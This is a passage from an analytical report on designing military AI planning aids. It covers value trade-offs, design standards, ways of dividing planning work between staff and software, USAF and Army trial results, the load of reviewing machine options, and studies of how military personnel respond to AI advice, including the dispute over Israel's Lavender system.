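One method is a *trade-off*, in which the staff decides how much of one value makes up for a loss of the other. If an hour in hand is worth 3 points and an hour of study is worth 2, the quick plan scores 50, the checked plan 47 and the thorough plan 41, so the aid recommends the quick plan. If the weights are swapped, the scores are 35, 38 and 44, and the aid recommends the thorough plan.

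No choice of weights makes the checked plan the sole winner. Let *s* be the hours of study, *a* the points for each hour in hand and *b* the points for each hour of study. With 17 − *s* hours in hand, the score is *a*(17 − *s*) + *bs*, or 17*a* + (*b* − *a*)*s*. If *b* is larger than *a*, more study always raises the score, and if *b* is smaller, more study always lowers it. Either way, the highest score is at one extreme, but most officers would probably say that the first hours of study matter far more than the tenth. A formula could account for that, but somebody would have to decide how quickly the benefit falls.

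The other common method is to set *fixed minimums*, which van de Poel calls satisficing. Suppose the staff requires at least 3 hours of study and at least 10 hours in hand. The quick plan has too little study and the thorough plan leaves too few hours in hand, so the aid recommends the checked plan. The recommendation has changed because of the method, since the facts and values are the same as before. A staff that doesn't know which method its aid uses can't tell how much of the recommendation comes from the situation.

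Minimums suit obligations that no other advantage should outweigh, such as those in the law of war. But a plan with 2 hours and 55 minutes of study and plenty of time in hand would fail, while a worse plan with exactly 3 hours might pass. Minimums can also rule out every plan. If new intelligence indicates that the enemy could arrive in 30 hours, the three plans have 10, 7 and 1 hours in hand, and none meets both minimums.

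The staff might then *redesign* the plan to remove the conflict. Drivers need fuel and residents need boarding points whichever route the commander picks. If a warning order starts those 5 hours of preparation at once, the checked plan is complete at hour 19, with 11 hours to spare, and meets both minimums again. The quick plan would finish at the same time, so cutting the study to an hour no longer saves any time. The staff has to limit the early work to tasks that every route needs, or the preparations will start to determine the route.

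Rewording a requirement is sometimes enough to resolve a conflict between values. When refrigerator makers had to replace a coolant that damaged the ozone layer, they first took safety to mean a coolant that does not burn, which ruled out some of the options that were best for the climate. Greenpeace persuaded a former East German manufacturer to use a flammable coolant anyway. The refrigerator passed its safety certification because the risk of explosion for the whole appliance was low, and other European makers followed. But rewording can also weaken a value. If a staff redefines "3 hours of study" to include the time officers spend waiting for the briefing, the conflict remains because the officers still study for less than 3 hours.

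When none of this works, the staff should *refer* the conflict to the commander, with the raw figures and the minimum that cannot be met. Referral also makes sense when the options are too different for a score to decide between them. *Parity and the resolution of value conflicts in design* (2022) argues that such options can be "on a par", and that designers can still choose between them rationally. One sign of parity is that a small improvement to one option doesn't settle the choice. If leaving at night and leaving at dawn were exactly equal, saving ten gallons of fuel at dawn would make dawn the better option. Few commanders would decide on that basis, and an aid that does so is treating a hard choice as one that a small difference can settle.

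When scores are combined, adding an option to the list can change how the others compare. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no general method can merge several people's rankings of three or more options into one ranking and still meet a few modest conditions. The proof also applies to rankings by several criteria. One condition is that adding a third option should not change how two others compare, and the 100-point method in the Army's guide breaks it. The northern route (10,000 gallons, 4 expected casualties) and the river route (9,900 gallons, 12 casualties) tied at 100 points each. If planners add the hill road, at 12,000 gallons and 5 casualties, it becomes the new worst case for fuel, and the northern route's fuel score rises from 0 to 95. The northern route now totals 195, the river route 100 and the hill road 88, so the tie is broken even though the first two routes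 have not changed. Fixed scales avoid this problem, but someone then has to state how many gallons are worth a casualty.

People often disagree about what they want, and the hierarchy can help to find out where they disagree, as van de Poel suggested in a lecture that Delft Design for Values (2018) summarised. An operations officer and a civil affairs officer may both put civilian safety first, but the operations officer means the fewest deaths on the road and the civil affairs officer means the fewest people left in town. Two separate norms might help them, whereas more argument about the importance of safety will not. They may also agree on a requirement for different reasons, one wanting the 48-hour rule for the residents' sake and the other for the drivers'. Van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise may just reflect the views of whoever has the most power, and in a headquarters that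 is unlikely to be the residents.

### Three published procedures

The most formal procedure designers can use is IEEE 7000, a standard that the engineers' association IEEE (2021) published for organisations of any size. Technology and Society's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* describes four main processes. An organisation explores how and where people will use the system, elicits and prioritises values, identifies "ethical value requirements", and then designs according to risk. A fifth process, transparency management, accompanies these four.

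The most useful part for a planning aid may be the *value register*, a record that links each value to the requirements meant to serve it. An organisation can use it to recall why it took or rejected a decision (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2022). If the system in use doesn't reflect a value, the organisation can start a new analysis. The register for the evacuation aid would record the 48-hour rule and the engineers' reason for it. If officers in an exercise accepted every old survey without reading it, the organisation would reopen that entry. NATO lists IEEE's standard in one of its architecture reports, which shows interest but not that any NATO planning aid follows the standard.

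IEEE 7000 sets out how to organise the work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe four properties that the finished combination of people and software should have. They suggest ways to put each property into practice, using automated cars and software that screens job applicants as examples.

| Property | A way to put it into practice | In the evacuation aid |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit moral limits on use | Map the situations and moral reasons involved, then constrain the software, as geofencing keeps a drone out of an area | The aid has no function for matching the passenger list against a list of suspects |
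| Compatible representations | Decide what people and software each need to represent, and agree on contested terms | "Usable" means "can carry a loaded bus today" to the planner and the aid alike |
| Ability and authority to match responsibility | Check people's real skills, time and tools against their formal powers | The officer who accepts an old survey can assess bridges and stop the ranking |
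| Links from the software's actions to people's decisions | Record decisions so that people know what they answer for, and others can work back from a result | From a bus stuck at the bridge, an inspector can find who accepted the survey |

The third property is that a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. The 48-hour rule as written does not ensure this. It should specify an engineer, because "a named officer" could be a watchkeeper who has the right password but knows nothing about bridges.

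Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider the properties necessary but not sufficient, and say that these properties do not immediately translate into design guidelines. How much of each property is enough depends on the case. They recommend value hierarchies as one way to link design choices to moral responsibility, so the two methods work well together.

The third procedure comes from the military field. Maathuis (2024), in *Human-Centred AI in Military Cyber Operations*, puts human needs, reasoning, input, control and feedback at the core of the design and surrounds them with three layers. The context layer covers the background of the operation and conditions such as the rules of engagement. The second layer contains norms (laws and professional codes) and values such as transparency and fairness. The technical layer contains requirements, data, the model and the finished system. Maathuis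 works through the layers for one task, which is to judge whether a cyber attack would cause excessive collateral damage.

This framework brings in the operation's own rules and intelligence early, and in more detail than a general standard can. But it is based on a literature review and an illustrative example, with no trial of a working system. It also places norms and values side by side without linking each value to a requirement, so a tester who found a fault could not easily tell which value it affected. A design team could sensibly take its list of military conditions from Maathuis, use the four properties as a checklist and keep the results in an IEEE-style register, but it would still have to find and justify every number itself.

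### What resists translation

Some values lose their meaning when designers turn them into a score. Proportionality is the clearest case in military planning. Under the law of war, an attack is disproportionate if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The question can come up even in an evacuation, for example if an enemy gun near a block of flats covers the road and the staff considers destroying it before the buses leave.

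An aid might divide the expected civilian deaths by the military advantage, rated from 1 to 10, and show green for any result below 1. If an attack would kill an expected 4 civilians and an officer rates the advantage at 5, the result is 0.8 and the screen shows green. If a colleague with the same facts about the attack rates the advantage at 3, the result is 1.33 and the screen shows red. Had the manufacturer used a scale of 1 to 100 with the same cut-off, equivalent ratings would have put both results well below 1, and both would have shown green. The legal judgement is made in choosing the rating and the cut-off, though the division makes it look like a calculation.

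The expected number of deaths is also misleading because it is the same for an attack that will certainly kill 4 people and one with a 5% chance of killing 80, though a commander may well judge them differently.

Better data would not solve this problem. Verdiesen cites Kroes and van de Poel, who hold that nobody can measure values objectively because choosing the measure already takes a value judgement. They advise designers to base their measures on the law, existing codes and experience with earlier designs. That works fairly well for the age of a survey but helps less with "excessive", which the law does not quantify. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also expect moral limits to stay imprecise, and want people to be able to decide when a system should depart from them.

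Designers can still write requirements for the material a commander needs to judge proportionality. For the attack on the gun, they could require the aid to show low, middle and high estimates of civilian deaths, the source and age of its information about who is in the flats, and at least two ways of protecting the convoy without the attack. A tester can check each of these. The aid would not give proportionality a score or colour rating. The commander, after hearing the legal adviser, would write down why the harm is or is not excessive.

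## Dividing planning work between people and machine

Proportionality is one judgement a staff should leave to the commander. A plan also contains hundreds of smaller judgements, along with a great deal of copying, measuring and formatting that needs little judgement. Somebody has to decide how much of this work to give to the software.

### Four kinds of work

Engineers long described the division of work between people and machines with a single scale that ran from "the person does everything" to "the machine does everything". *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaced it with four scales, one each for gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting on the decision. A designer can set each scale separately.

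| Function | Work in the evacuation | Level of automation | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Collect orders, maps, bridge surveys and patient lists | High | Report what no database contains |
| Analysing | Work out bus loads, travel times and exposure to enemy guns | High for arithmetic, low for forecasts of the enemy | Question the assumptions |
| Deciding | Pick the route and the boarding order | Low | Choose |
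| Acting | Write the order and send it to units | High for drafting, none for sending | Release the order |

Parasuraman and colleagues want designers to judge a setting first by its effect on people's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills, and then by the software's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. The effect on people comes first because automation changes their work as well as reducing it. If the aid collects the bridge surveys, for example, the engineer officer no longer has to collect them but does have to notice when one is missing, which is harder because nothing on the screen shows the gap.

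A design standard from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, requires that users have an active role with meaningful tasks at every level of automation, because passive users can't stay aware of a system's state. An officer who only clicks "accept" on finished routes does not have such a role.

The four scales are less independent than they appear in the table. An aid with a low setting for deciding can still determine the decision through its analysis, as the ranking did for Major Mahomes. A designer who wants people to choose the route must therefore also consider how much of the analysis they can see and change.

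### Patterns for sharing a task

A level of automation describes how much the machine does, but not when people step in or what they need to know when they do. *Team design patterns* are reusable descriptions of how people and machines share a task. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) describes five patterns that were written with robots and weapons in mind but also fit a planning aid.

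| Pattern | How it might work in the evacuation | What people need |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time control | A planner changes a departure time and the aid redraws the schedule at once | An accurate picture of the situation |
| Distributed real-time control | Engineer, intelligence and transport officers each adjust their part | A complete picture between them |
| Prior control | The staff tells the aid in advance exactly what to do if a road closes | The ability to foresee what may happen |
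| Goal-based control | The staff asks for the schedule that gets everyone out soonest | Foresight, and an understanding of how the aid turns a goal into a plan |
| Human-machine teaming | Planner and aid build the schedule together, each stepping in where useful | Justified trust, which grows with experience |

Each pattern combines choices about what people control, when they control it and who controls it. With three options for each, there are 27 possible combinations. Van Diggelen and colleagues advise using the patterns lower in the table only for a compelling reason, because these patterns need more sophisticated software and make it harder to say who is responsible. They considered teaming infeasible at the time because software was not good enough at it. AI agents have improved a great deal since, but planners in each headquarters would still need experience with an agent before they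 had good reason to trust it.

Goal-based control appeals to a busy staff because a goal takes only seconds to type, but the planner has to know the software well enough to predict what plan it will produce. For example, given the harmless-sounding goal "Get everyone out soonest", the software may fill the first buses with whoever can walk quickest, because that makes the schedule fastest.

*Playbooks* are a form of prior control. The staff and the software share a set of plays agreed in advance, and a planner delegates by calling one, much as a football coach does. Van Diggelen and colleagues mention playbooks in passing and cite a 2005 paper by C. A. Miller.

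The evacuation staff could write a play named "bridge out". Under this play, buses that have not reached the bridge stop at the school, buses that have crossed keep going, and the aid drafts a new schedule over the hill road for the transport officer to approve. The staff may have spent an hour arguing over where the buses should wait, and an officer in a hurry can use the result by calling the play, which takes a few seconds.

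However, a play can fail in situations the staff did not foresee. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a drone that is told not to fly low over sacred buildings and then meets a funeral procession, which nobody had anticipated. Similarly, the "bridge out" play might send four buses with 200 people to a school that is now under fire. Each play should list the conditions that make it unsafe, and the officer who calls it should check for them.

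### Work that people and software do together

The 2023 chapter *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, by van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, reserves all moral decisions for people, defining these as decisions that affect human values. Under this rule, a machine may carry out a moral decision that people have already made, but it must not act autonomously in any way that influences the outcome.

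Read strictly, this would rule out most planning aids, because ranking the routes influences which one the commander picks. Yet the chapter also recommends a pattern in which a person performs a moral task in close collaboration with a machine, and its examples include analysing courses of action and estimating collateral damage. The two positions are compatible only if the person does the task with the machine's help. A planner who sets the criteria and tries different departure times to see what changes meets that condition, but one who just approves a finished ranking probably does not.

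*Coactive design* is a method for designing this sort of joint work. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues developed it for people working with robots (*Coactive Design*, 2014). They object to simply splitting a job into tasks and assigning each to a person or a machine, because what one does usually depends on what the other is doing. A dependency is *hard* if one partner cannot do the job without the other, and *soft* if one could manage alone but would do better with help, such as a warning or a reminder. They think that how well a team handles soft dependencies often separates great teams from good ones.

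Each partner has to meet three requirements, and these apply in both directions.

- **Observability:** each can see the relevant parts of the other's status and knowledge. The planner can see which survey the aid is using, and the aid has a record that the planner chose the hill road on purpose.
- **Predictability:** each can rely on what the other will do. The aid never changes an approved route without notice, and planners enter road closures in the agreed way.
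- **Directability:** each can influence what the other does. The engineer can stop the ranking, and the aid can request a new survey.

The designer's aim is enough of each to support the work, since too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

To find out what is enough, designers fill in a table that lists the capacities a task requires and compares ways of sharing the task between people and machines. For the person or machine doing the task, green means fully capable, yellow means not perfectly reliable, orange means capable only with help, and red means incapable. For the helper, green means the help would save effort, yellow means it would improve reliability, orange means the task requires it, and red means the helper cannot help. The shortened table below covers one task, establishing whether the bridge can carry loaded buses.

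| Capacity needed | Aid does it | Engineer helps | Engineer does it | Aid helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the latest survey | Yellow: misses reports that nobody has filed | Yellow: hears of them by radio | Yellow: may overlook one of hundreds | Yellow: searches them all |
| Judge whether the survey is still valid | Orange: knows its age, but not what has crossed the bridge since | Orange: supplies recent traffic and flooding | Green | Green: lists the events to consider |
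| Inspect the pier | Red | The engineer would have to take over | Green | Red |

The first arrangement fails at the pier, so the engineer has to do the task. The table also shows where the aid is useful. A designer who asked only whether the engineer or the software should do the task might have chosen the engineer and left out the search function.

Help can create new dependencies. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person who needs a guide dog to navigate, and so also needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, an engineer who relies on the aid to find surveys needs to know when the aid last received any.

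### Setting limits early and adjusting late

The staff has time to think before an operation but may have to guess at the circumstances. By the time it knows them, during the operation, it may have only minutes to decide. In their 2023 chapter, van Diggelen and colleagues therefore recommend making as many of the moral decisions as possible beforehand and keeping real-time control for last-minute changes.

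The researchers also tried out a human-machine team with eight soldiers, who walked on a treadmill through a virtual search-and-rescue mission with dog-shaped robots. Several said that human control mattered but should not add to their workload, for instance by making them approve many of the robot's activities. They also felt less in control when they could not tell what an out-of-sight robot was doing. In response, the researchers added requirements to limit communication and to keep soldiers aware of the robot's location and activities. A simulation with only eight soldiers can't establish how much approval is too much.

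Suppose the aid in the evacuation proposes 60 changes to the bus schedule overnight. An officer who needs three minutes to consider each would spend three hours on them. The commander could instead decide in the evening that the aid may shift a departure by up to ten minutes without review, provided that the route, the passengers and the boarding order stay the same. If 50 changes fall within that limit, the officer can review the other ten in half an hour. The limit has to apply to the total shift for each bus, because six ten-minute delays would add up to an hour.

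This arrangement works only if the other changes reach a person. The aid can refer a change that breaks a written limit, but it cannot refer a problem that nobody anticipated. For example, a ten-minute delay might break no rule about routes or boarding but leave patients waiting outside in freezing rain. Someone therefore has to keep watching the operation and be able to stop the automatic changes at any time.

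### Fast plans in Las Vegas

The US Air Force has tested AI planners in a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In DASH-2, held in 2025, six companies and one military team built software that chose the best available weapon system for each target.

*Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025) gives the official results. Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour. Overall, the machines generated 30 times as many options as people working alone and were about as accurate.

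Major General Robert Claude was less enthusiastic when he spoke to reporters. People took about 16 minutes to generate three courses of action, while the AI generated ten in roughly eight seconds, but some of the AI's plans were not completely viable. He described the errors as subtle, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). In one example from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, the software proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather.

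The two accounts are compatible, because software that is as accurate as people but generates 30 times as many options also generates 30 times as many bad ones. Claude attributed the errors to the developers having only two weeks, and expected later versions to do better. Henley reports that in one case a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. That is encouraging, but it also means that a small change in an update could greatly reduce the share.

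In DASH-3, later that year, the tools had to generate fuller courses of action. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 97% of the best tool's courses of action were "viable and tactically valid". American, Canadian and British personnel typically took around 19 minutes, and only 48% of their options met that standard. The organisers saw no hallucinations, which are facts the software invents.

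Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, explained in an interview why people had done so badly. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* reports his caveats:

- The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training, such as protecting a disabled navy ship. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.
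- Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand. Under deliberate time pressure, people forgot or misremembered them, while the best software retained everything.
- Participants used unclassified substitutes for the networks and data they knew.
- The company with the 97% tool had first cleaned up the spreadsheets and reworked the written guidance so that its software could digest them.
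- The figure belongs to the best of several tools, none of which was ready for operational use.
- Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how to develop an executable plan.

If software handled all 13 steps, each with an independent 97% chance of success, the whole chain would succeed only 67% of the time. DASH-3 can't show that the tools had overcome the weather problem from DASH-2, because the organisers introduced weather effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

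DASH-3 is still good evidence that software can combine 20 pages of unfamiliar figures better than tired people under pressure can, but it is much weaker evidence about how software would compare with a brigade staff planning a familiar kind of operation over a day. A "viable" output may also need more work. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on.

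In May 2026, the Air Force connected several tools in a larger experiment called MASH. One tool recommended what to do about a target, the next ranked the means of doing it, and a third built courses of action around the top matches. Captain Adam Sochia says in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that one task used to take the team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tool they completed five or six in that time. This is one officer's estimate, and DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reported that the data were still being analyzed.

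Ohlund wants the software to consider every possible combination and present commanders with the best "menu of decisions". But when tools run in sequence, each tool's ranking limits the options available to the next. If the first two tools each keep only the best 5 of 20 candidates, the third starts with a sixteenth of the possible combinations, and the commander sees only the options that remain after the third ranking.

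Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that Ohlund has since said the experiments are moving towards ambiguous problems with trade-offs and no perfect answer. A viability score will be less informative for these problems, because the commander still has to choose when two options, such as leaving at night and leaving at dawn, are both viable.

### Two army staffs

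Army trials are closer to the work of a brigade. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) describes one at the US Army Command and General Staff College that covered only mission analysis. Fourteen students worked in the usual way with minimal AI support. Two others built AI agents on Vantage, a Palantir platform. One agent studied the order and listed tasks, constraints and risks, one handled intelligence, and one combined their results. A fourth turned the other agents' output into a briefing without access to the original documents.

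The fourteen students took about five hours, or roughly 70 person-hours in total. The pair took two hours, or 4 person-hours, and spent half of that time setting up the agents. Weist and Kepley rated the AI briefing 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% without the slides that depended on maps and diagrams, which the agents could describe but not draw. The agents' problem and mission statements were clearer and more concise than the students'.

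Equivalence measures how closely the two briefings match, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that 40% of the AI briefing was wrong, and a mistake shared by both briefings would have raised the score. The trial also had only one team on each side. The agents ran on models about as capable as GPT-4.1, which was well behind the best models by the end of 2026, so the finding that they had trouble with maps may already be out of date.

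The missing risk assessments are more worrying. Weist and Kepley trace such omissions to gaps in the agents' instructions, which the students had generated with another language model. A stronger model might have added the risks without being told to, but a staff can't rely on that. The combining agent also proposed the criteria for comparing courses of action. The commander is responsible for approving those criteria, but a tired commander could easily approve a well-written list without thinking about what it leaves out.

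A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division divided the work differently during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, who served on its staff, describe the exercise for the Modern War Institute. The plans officer, the operations officer and the commander developed the courses of action by hand at the map. The plans officer then described the chosen defence aloud for 20 minutes, while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. Software transcribed the talk, and 30 minutes later an AI tool had drafted the brigade's order in the correct format.

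When the division's order arrived, the staff also used AI to extract its tasks and deadlines, and sent its own units a warning order within an hour. The executive officer had a tool generate awkward questions for a staff meeting, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early. The brigade produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each, which left its units two thirds of the available time.

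The drafts contained wrong unit names, phase lines in reverse order, invented names for control measures, and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The section chiefs caught these errors because they refused to assume the output had been checked. The captains cannot say how many errors went unnoticed. They are also enthusiasts describing their own experience, and they had no comparison staff.

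Even so, the brigade's sequence has a clear advantage over the college's, because a staff that speaks its plan first can check the draft against what it said. The plans officer knew the plan before reading the draft, so a reversed phase line would look wrong at once. The two students had no analysis of their own to compare with the agents' work. Checking against the spoken plan helps less with travel times, which the officer may never have mentioned, so someone has to calculate those separately.

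### The review load

One DASH-2 vendor produced 6,000 options in an hour. A planner who spent one minute on each would need 100 hours to review them all, or five hours to review the roughly 300 options for a single problem. A headquarters would need 100 reviewers to keep pace, and a minute may not be enough to notice that an infrared-guided weapon is a poor choice under cloud.

Better software produces fewer faulty options, but planners still have to read all 6,000. Of those, 1,800 would be faulty at 70% validity, 600 at 90%, and still 180 at 97%.

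Planners won't read every option, so they need a way to narrow them down. The figures below assume 20 problems with 300 options each.

| Method | Options to read | Time at one minute each | Who or what now does the judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 6,000 | 100 hours | The staff |
| Remove options that break fixed rules (here, 30%) | 4,200 | 70 hours | Whoever wrote the rules |
| Sort each problem's options into 10 groups and read one from each | 200 | 3 hours 20 minutes | The software's measure of similarity |
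| Read the top three for each problem | 60 | 1 hour | Whoever set the weights |
| Read three at random for each problem | 60 | 1 hour | The staff for those 60, nobody for the rest |
| Have a second AI check everything and read what it flags (here, 5%) | 300 | 5 hours | The second AI |
| Request only three options per problem | 60 | 1 hour | The staff, if it first specifies what it wants |

Fixed rules are the safest filter when the rule is clear and the data are good. A program can check 6,000 options for any that use infrared weapons under cloud more reliably than a person can. But the staff never sees the options that a bad rule removes, as happened when the four-hour limit eliminated the hill road. The aid should therefore report how many options each rule removed and let planners look at those options.

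How the aid groups options depends on how its software measures similarity. For example, if a northern route and a river route differ in distance and fuel use, the aid might put them in separate groups even though both fail if the same bridge fails.

*Ranking* saves the most time but can concentrate errors at the top of the list. Suppose the software ignores clouds and therefore overrates nine of the 300 options for one problem. Three of them could easily take the top three places, and the staff would then be choosing among bad options even though 97% of the full set was free of this error.

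Random samples are useful for testing a tool. If the staff checks 60 randomly chosen options and finds them all sound, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the total are bad. Nearly 300 of the 6,000 options could still be bad, including the one the commander wants.

A second AI is cheap, but it may miss the same problems as the first or rely on the same outdated data. Agents that reviewed each other's work did not reliably make the sepsis software safer.

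*Requesting fewer options* leaves the most judgement to people, because they have to say beforehand what they are looking for. For example, an evacuation planner could request three routes that share no bridge. But the staff may miss an idea they would never have thought to request. Ohlund defends large numbers of options because a commander who has many prepared can switch when the situation changes. That is a fair point, but an option is not really prepared until someone has checked it. The software could keep a large reserve of options, clearly marked as unchecked, and planners could examine an option properly before using it.

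Major General Luke Cropsey, who manages the Air Force's battle network programmes, favours giving software narrow tasks for the same reason. He told a conference that Air & Space Forces Magazine covered that, with narrow tasks, people still have a fairly good idea of what the result should look like and can check the software's work.

### A division for each step

In the division below, software does the jobs whose results someone can check against a source or a separate calculation. People make the choices that depend on judgments about what matters, and do enough of the thinking to notice when the software is wrong.

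| Step | Software | People | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt of mission | Sorts and summarises documents; drafts the timetable and warning order | Two officers read the whole order from above; the commander gives guidance | The Fort Polk brigade saved time here, but a missed instruction affects every later step |
| Mission analysis | Extracts tasks and constraints, with a link to each source; calculates distances; generates awkward questions | Question the assumptions, judge the enemy and assess risk; the commander sets the intent and criteria | The college's agents wrote well but omitted risk assessments |
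| Course of action development | Adds two or three options that differ in ways the staff specifies | Sketch their own options first | Planners who have built a plan know what a good one looks like; late additions can still widen the choice |
| Course of action analysis | Calculates schedules, fuel and losses; checks fixed rules; suggests extra enemy moves | Play both sides and decide which events to test | Software is better at long calculations, and officers learn the plan by playing it |
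| Course of action comparison | Shows raw figures, and how the order changes with different weights | Record a preference before seeing any ranking; set the weights | The weights express what the commander cares about |
| Course of action approval | Prepares the briefing and lists the facts that all options share | The commander chooses and accepts the risk | The commander has to answer for the choice |
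| Orders production | Drafts the order from the spoken plan; looks for contradictions | The officer who spoke the plan checks the draft; another recalculates key times; the commander approves it | The staff has an original to compare, and the Fort Polk drafts contained dangerous errors |

The third row differs from the practice of the Fort Polk brigade, which kept AI out of course of action development. The captains regard that as their most important finding, and a staff with a strong plans officer and enough time could reasonably do the same. But a tired staff may well settle on two routes over the same bridge, and software could then help by proposing the hill road. Because the planners will already have sketched their own routes, they can judge the suggestion better than if the aid had gone first.

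When time is short, the staff should first reduce the number of options it considers, and keep reading the order and sketching a plan itself. One course of action that the officers understand, with a prepared response in case, for example, a bridge fails, is safer than ten they have only seen in a ranking. If that still takes too long, the commander can let the software draft the first sketch, but should then have one officer look for reasons to reject it, starting with the facts the whole plan depends on.

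## Presenting machine advice so that planners judge it

Even with a sensible division of work, planners spend much of their day reading software recommendations and deciding whether to follow them. The few experiments on military personnel have mostly found that people rely too little on such advice, although writers on military AI often expect them to approve nearly everything. However, these experiments tested quick decisions about targets, while a planning staff may work on one plan for hours.

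### How military people respond to machine advice

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, has the largest military sample of these experiments. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of a real AI targeting aid and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the aid, especially if the strike would do a lot of harm to civilians. More detailed information closed this gap, and the researchers found no sign of automation bias. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky still urges caution about a single study.

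The researchers call the result algorithm aversion, but the gap in approval rates shows only that people trusted the aid less than they trusted officers. They may have trusted the aid too little or the officers too much, so closing the gap is not necessarily an improvement. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, explanations also promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of the advice. That effect should matter more to a designer than a higher approval rate.

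Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) counted mistakes directly in *What is Human in Judgment?*. In May 2025, they gave an aircraft recognition task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. The figures below cover AI advice in the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check it against the picture.

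| Outcome | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, share of trials with wrong advice, adjusted for age, sex, skill and views of AI | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI's advice was right, share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets made less than half as many errors of commission as the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that training may explain the difference, but they cannot prove it. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026)).

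The bottom row probably overstates how common algorithm aversion was. Kahn and colleagues concede that they cannot tell distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The percentages also seem to include rounds in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer. The cadets did five easier rounds each, or 1,180 in total, and about 44% of these, roughly 520, came with AI advice. The percentages are based on 516 rounds, which is nearly all of them. A cadet who was right, received matching advice and changed nothing would therefore count as averse.

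In an Australian experiment described in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets short films of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers and asked them to decide whether to shoot. Some films had labels like those image-recognition software produces, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither the correct labels nor the wrong ones had a statistically significant effect on the cadets' decisions. The researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be inaccurate, and the cadets could see for themselves whether the stranger was carrying a rifle or a camera.

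Ignoring good advice can be as deadly as following bad advice. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### The dispute over Gaza

Accounts of Israel's war in Gaza describe the reverse. Responsible Statecraft describes reports that software called Lavender scored every Gazan from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a Hamas militant. *Black Box Warfare* repeats reports that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets and that many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Ben Daniel's *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) argues more broadly that AI turned mass bombing into thousands of decisions that each looked legally defensible,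 and that a signature given in seconds "tells us remarkably little about who is being killed". According to Ynet's *‘That’s the building I need to strike’* (2026), anonymous Israeli military and intelligence personnel describe how they selected targets and what civilian casualties they expected in the documentary *NAZA*, by Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor.

The Israeli army rejects these accounts and denies that it let AI select targets or ignored the outcomes of strikes (Ben Kimon, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, 2026). According to Sharma's summary of the army's account, Lavender is a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence. A military official also said that targeting has seven stages, and that the people in the film worked only in the first and had no access to the rest (i24NEWS, *IDF*, 2026). Outside the army, RUSI's *Israel’s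 Targeting AI* warns against overstating what the software can do, and Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions in seconds were likely incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that human commanders had chosen to accept.

Public evidence does not settle how long officers usually took, because the witnesses are anonymous and the army is defending its own conduct. But the experiments do not refute the witnesses, because a soldier who distrusts software in a survey may still approve its suggestions quickly if a superior demands more targets. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if an organisation instructs personnel in its procedures to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation and not with a bias in the operator.

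The seven stages protect well against errors only if the later ones use information that did not come from the first. Otherwise, seven officers can approve the same mistake, just as several sections of the evacuation staff could approve the same unusable bridge.

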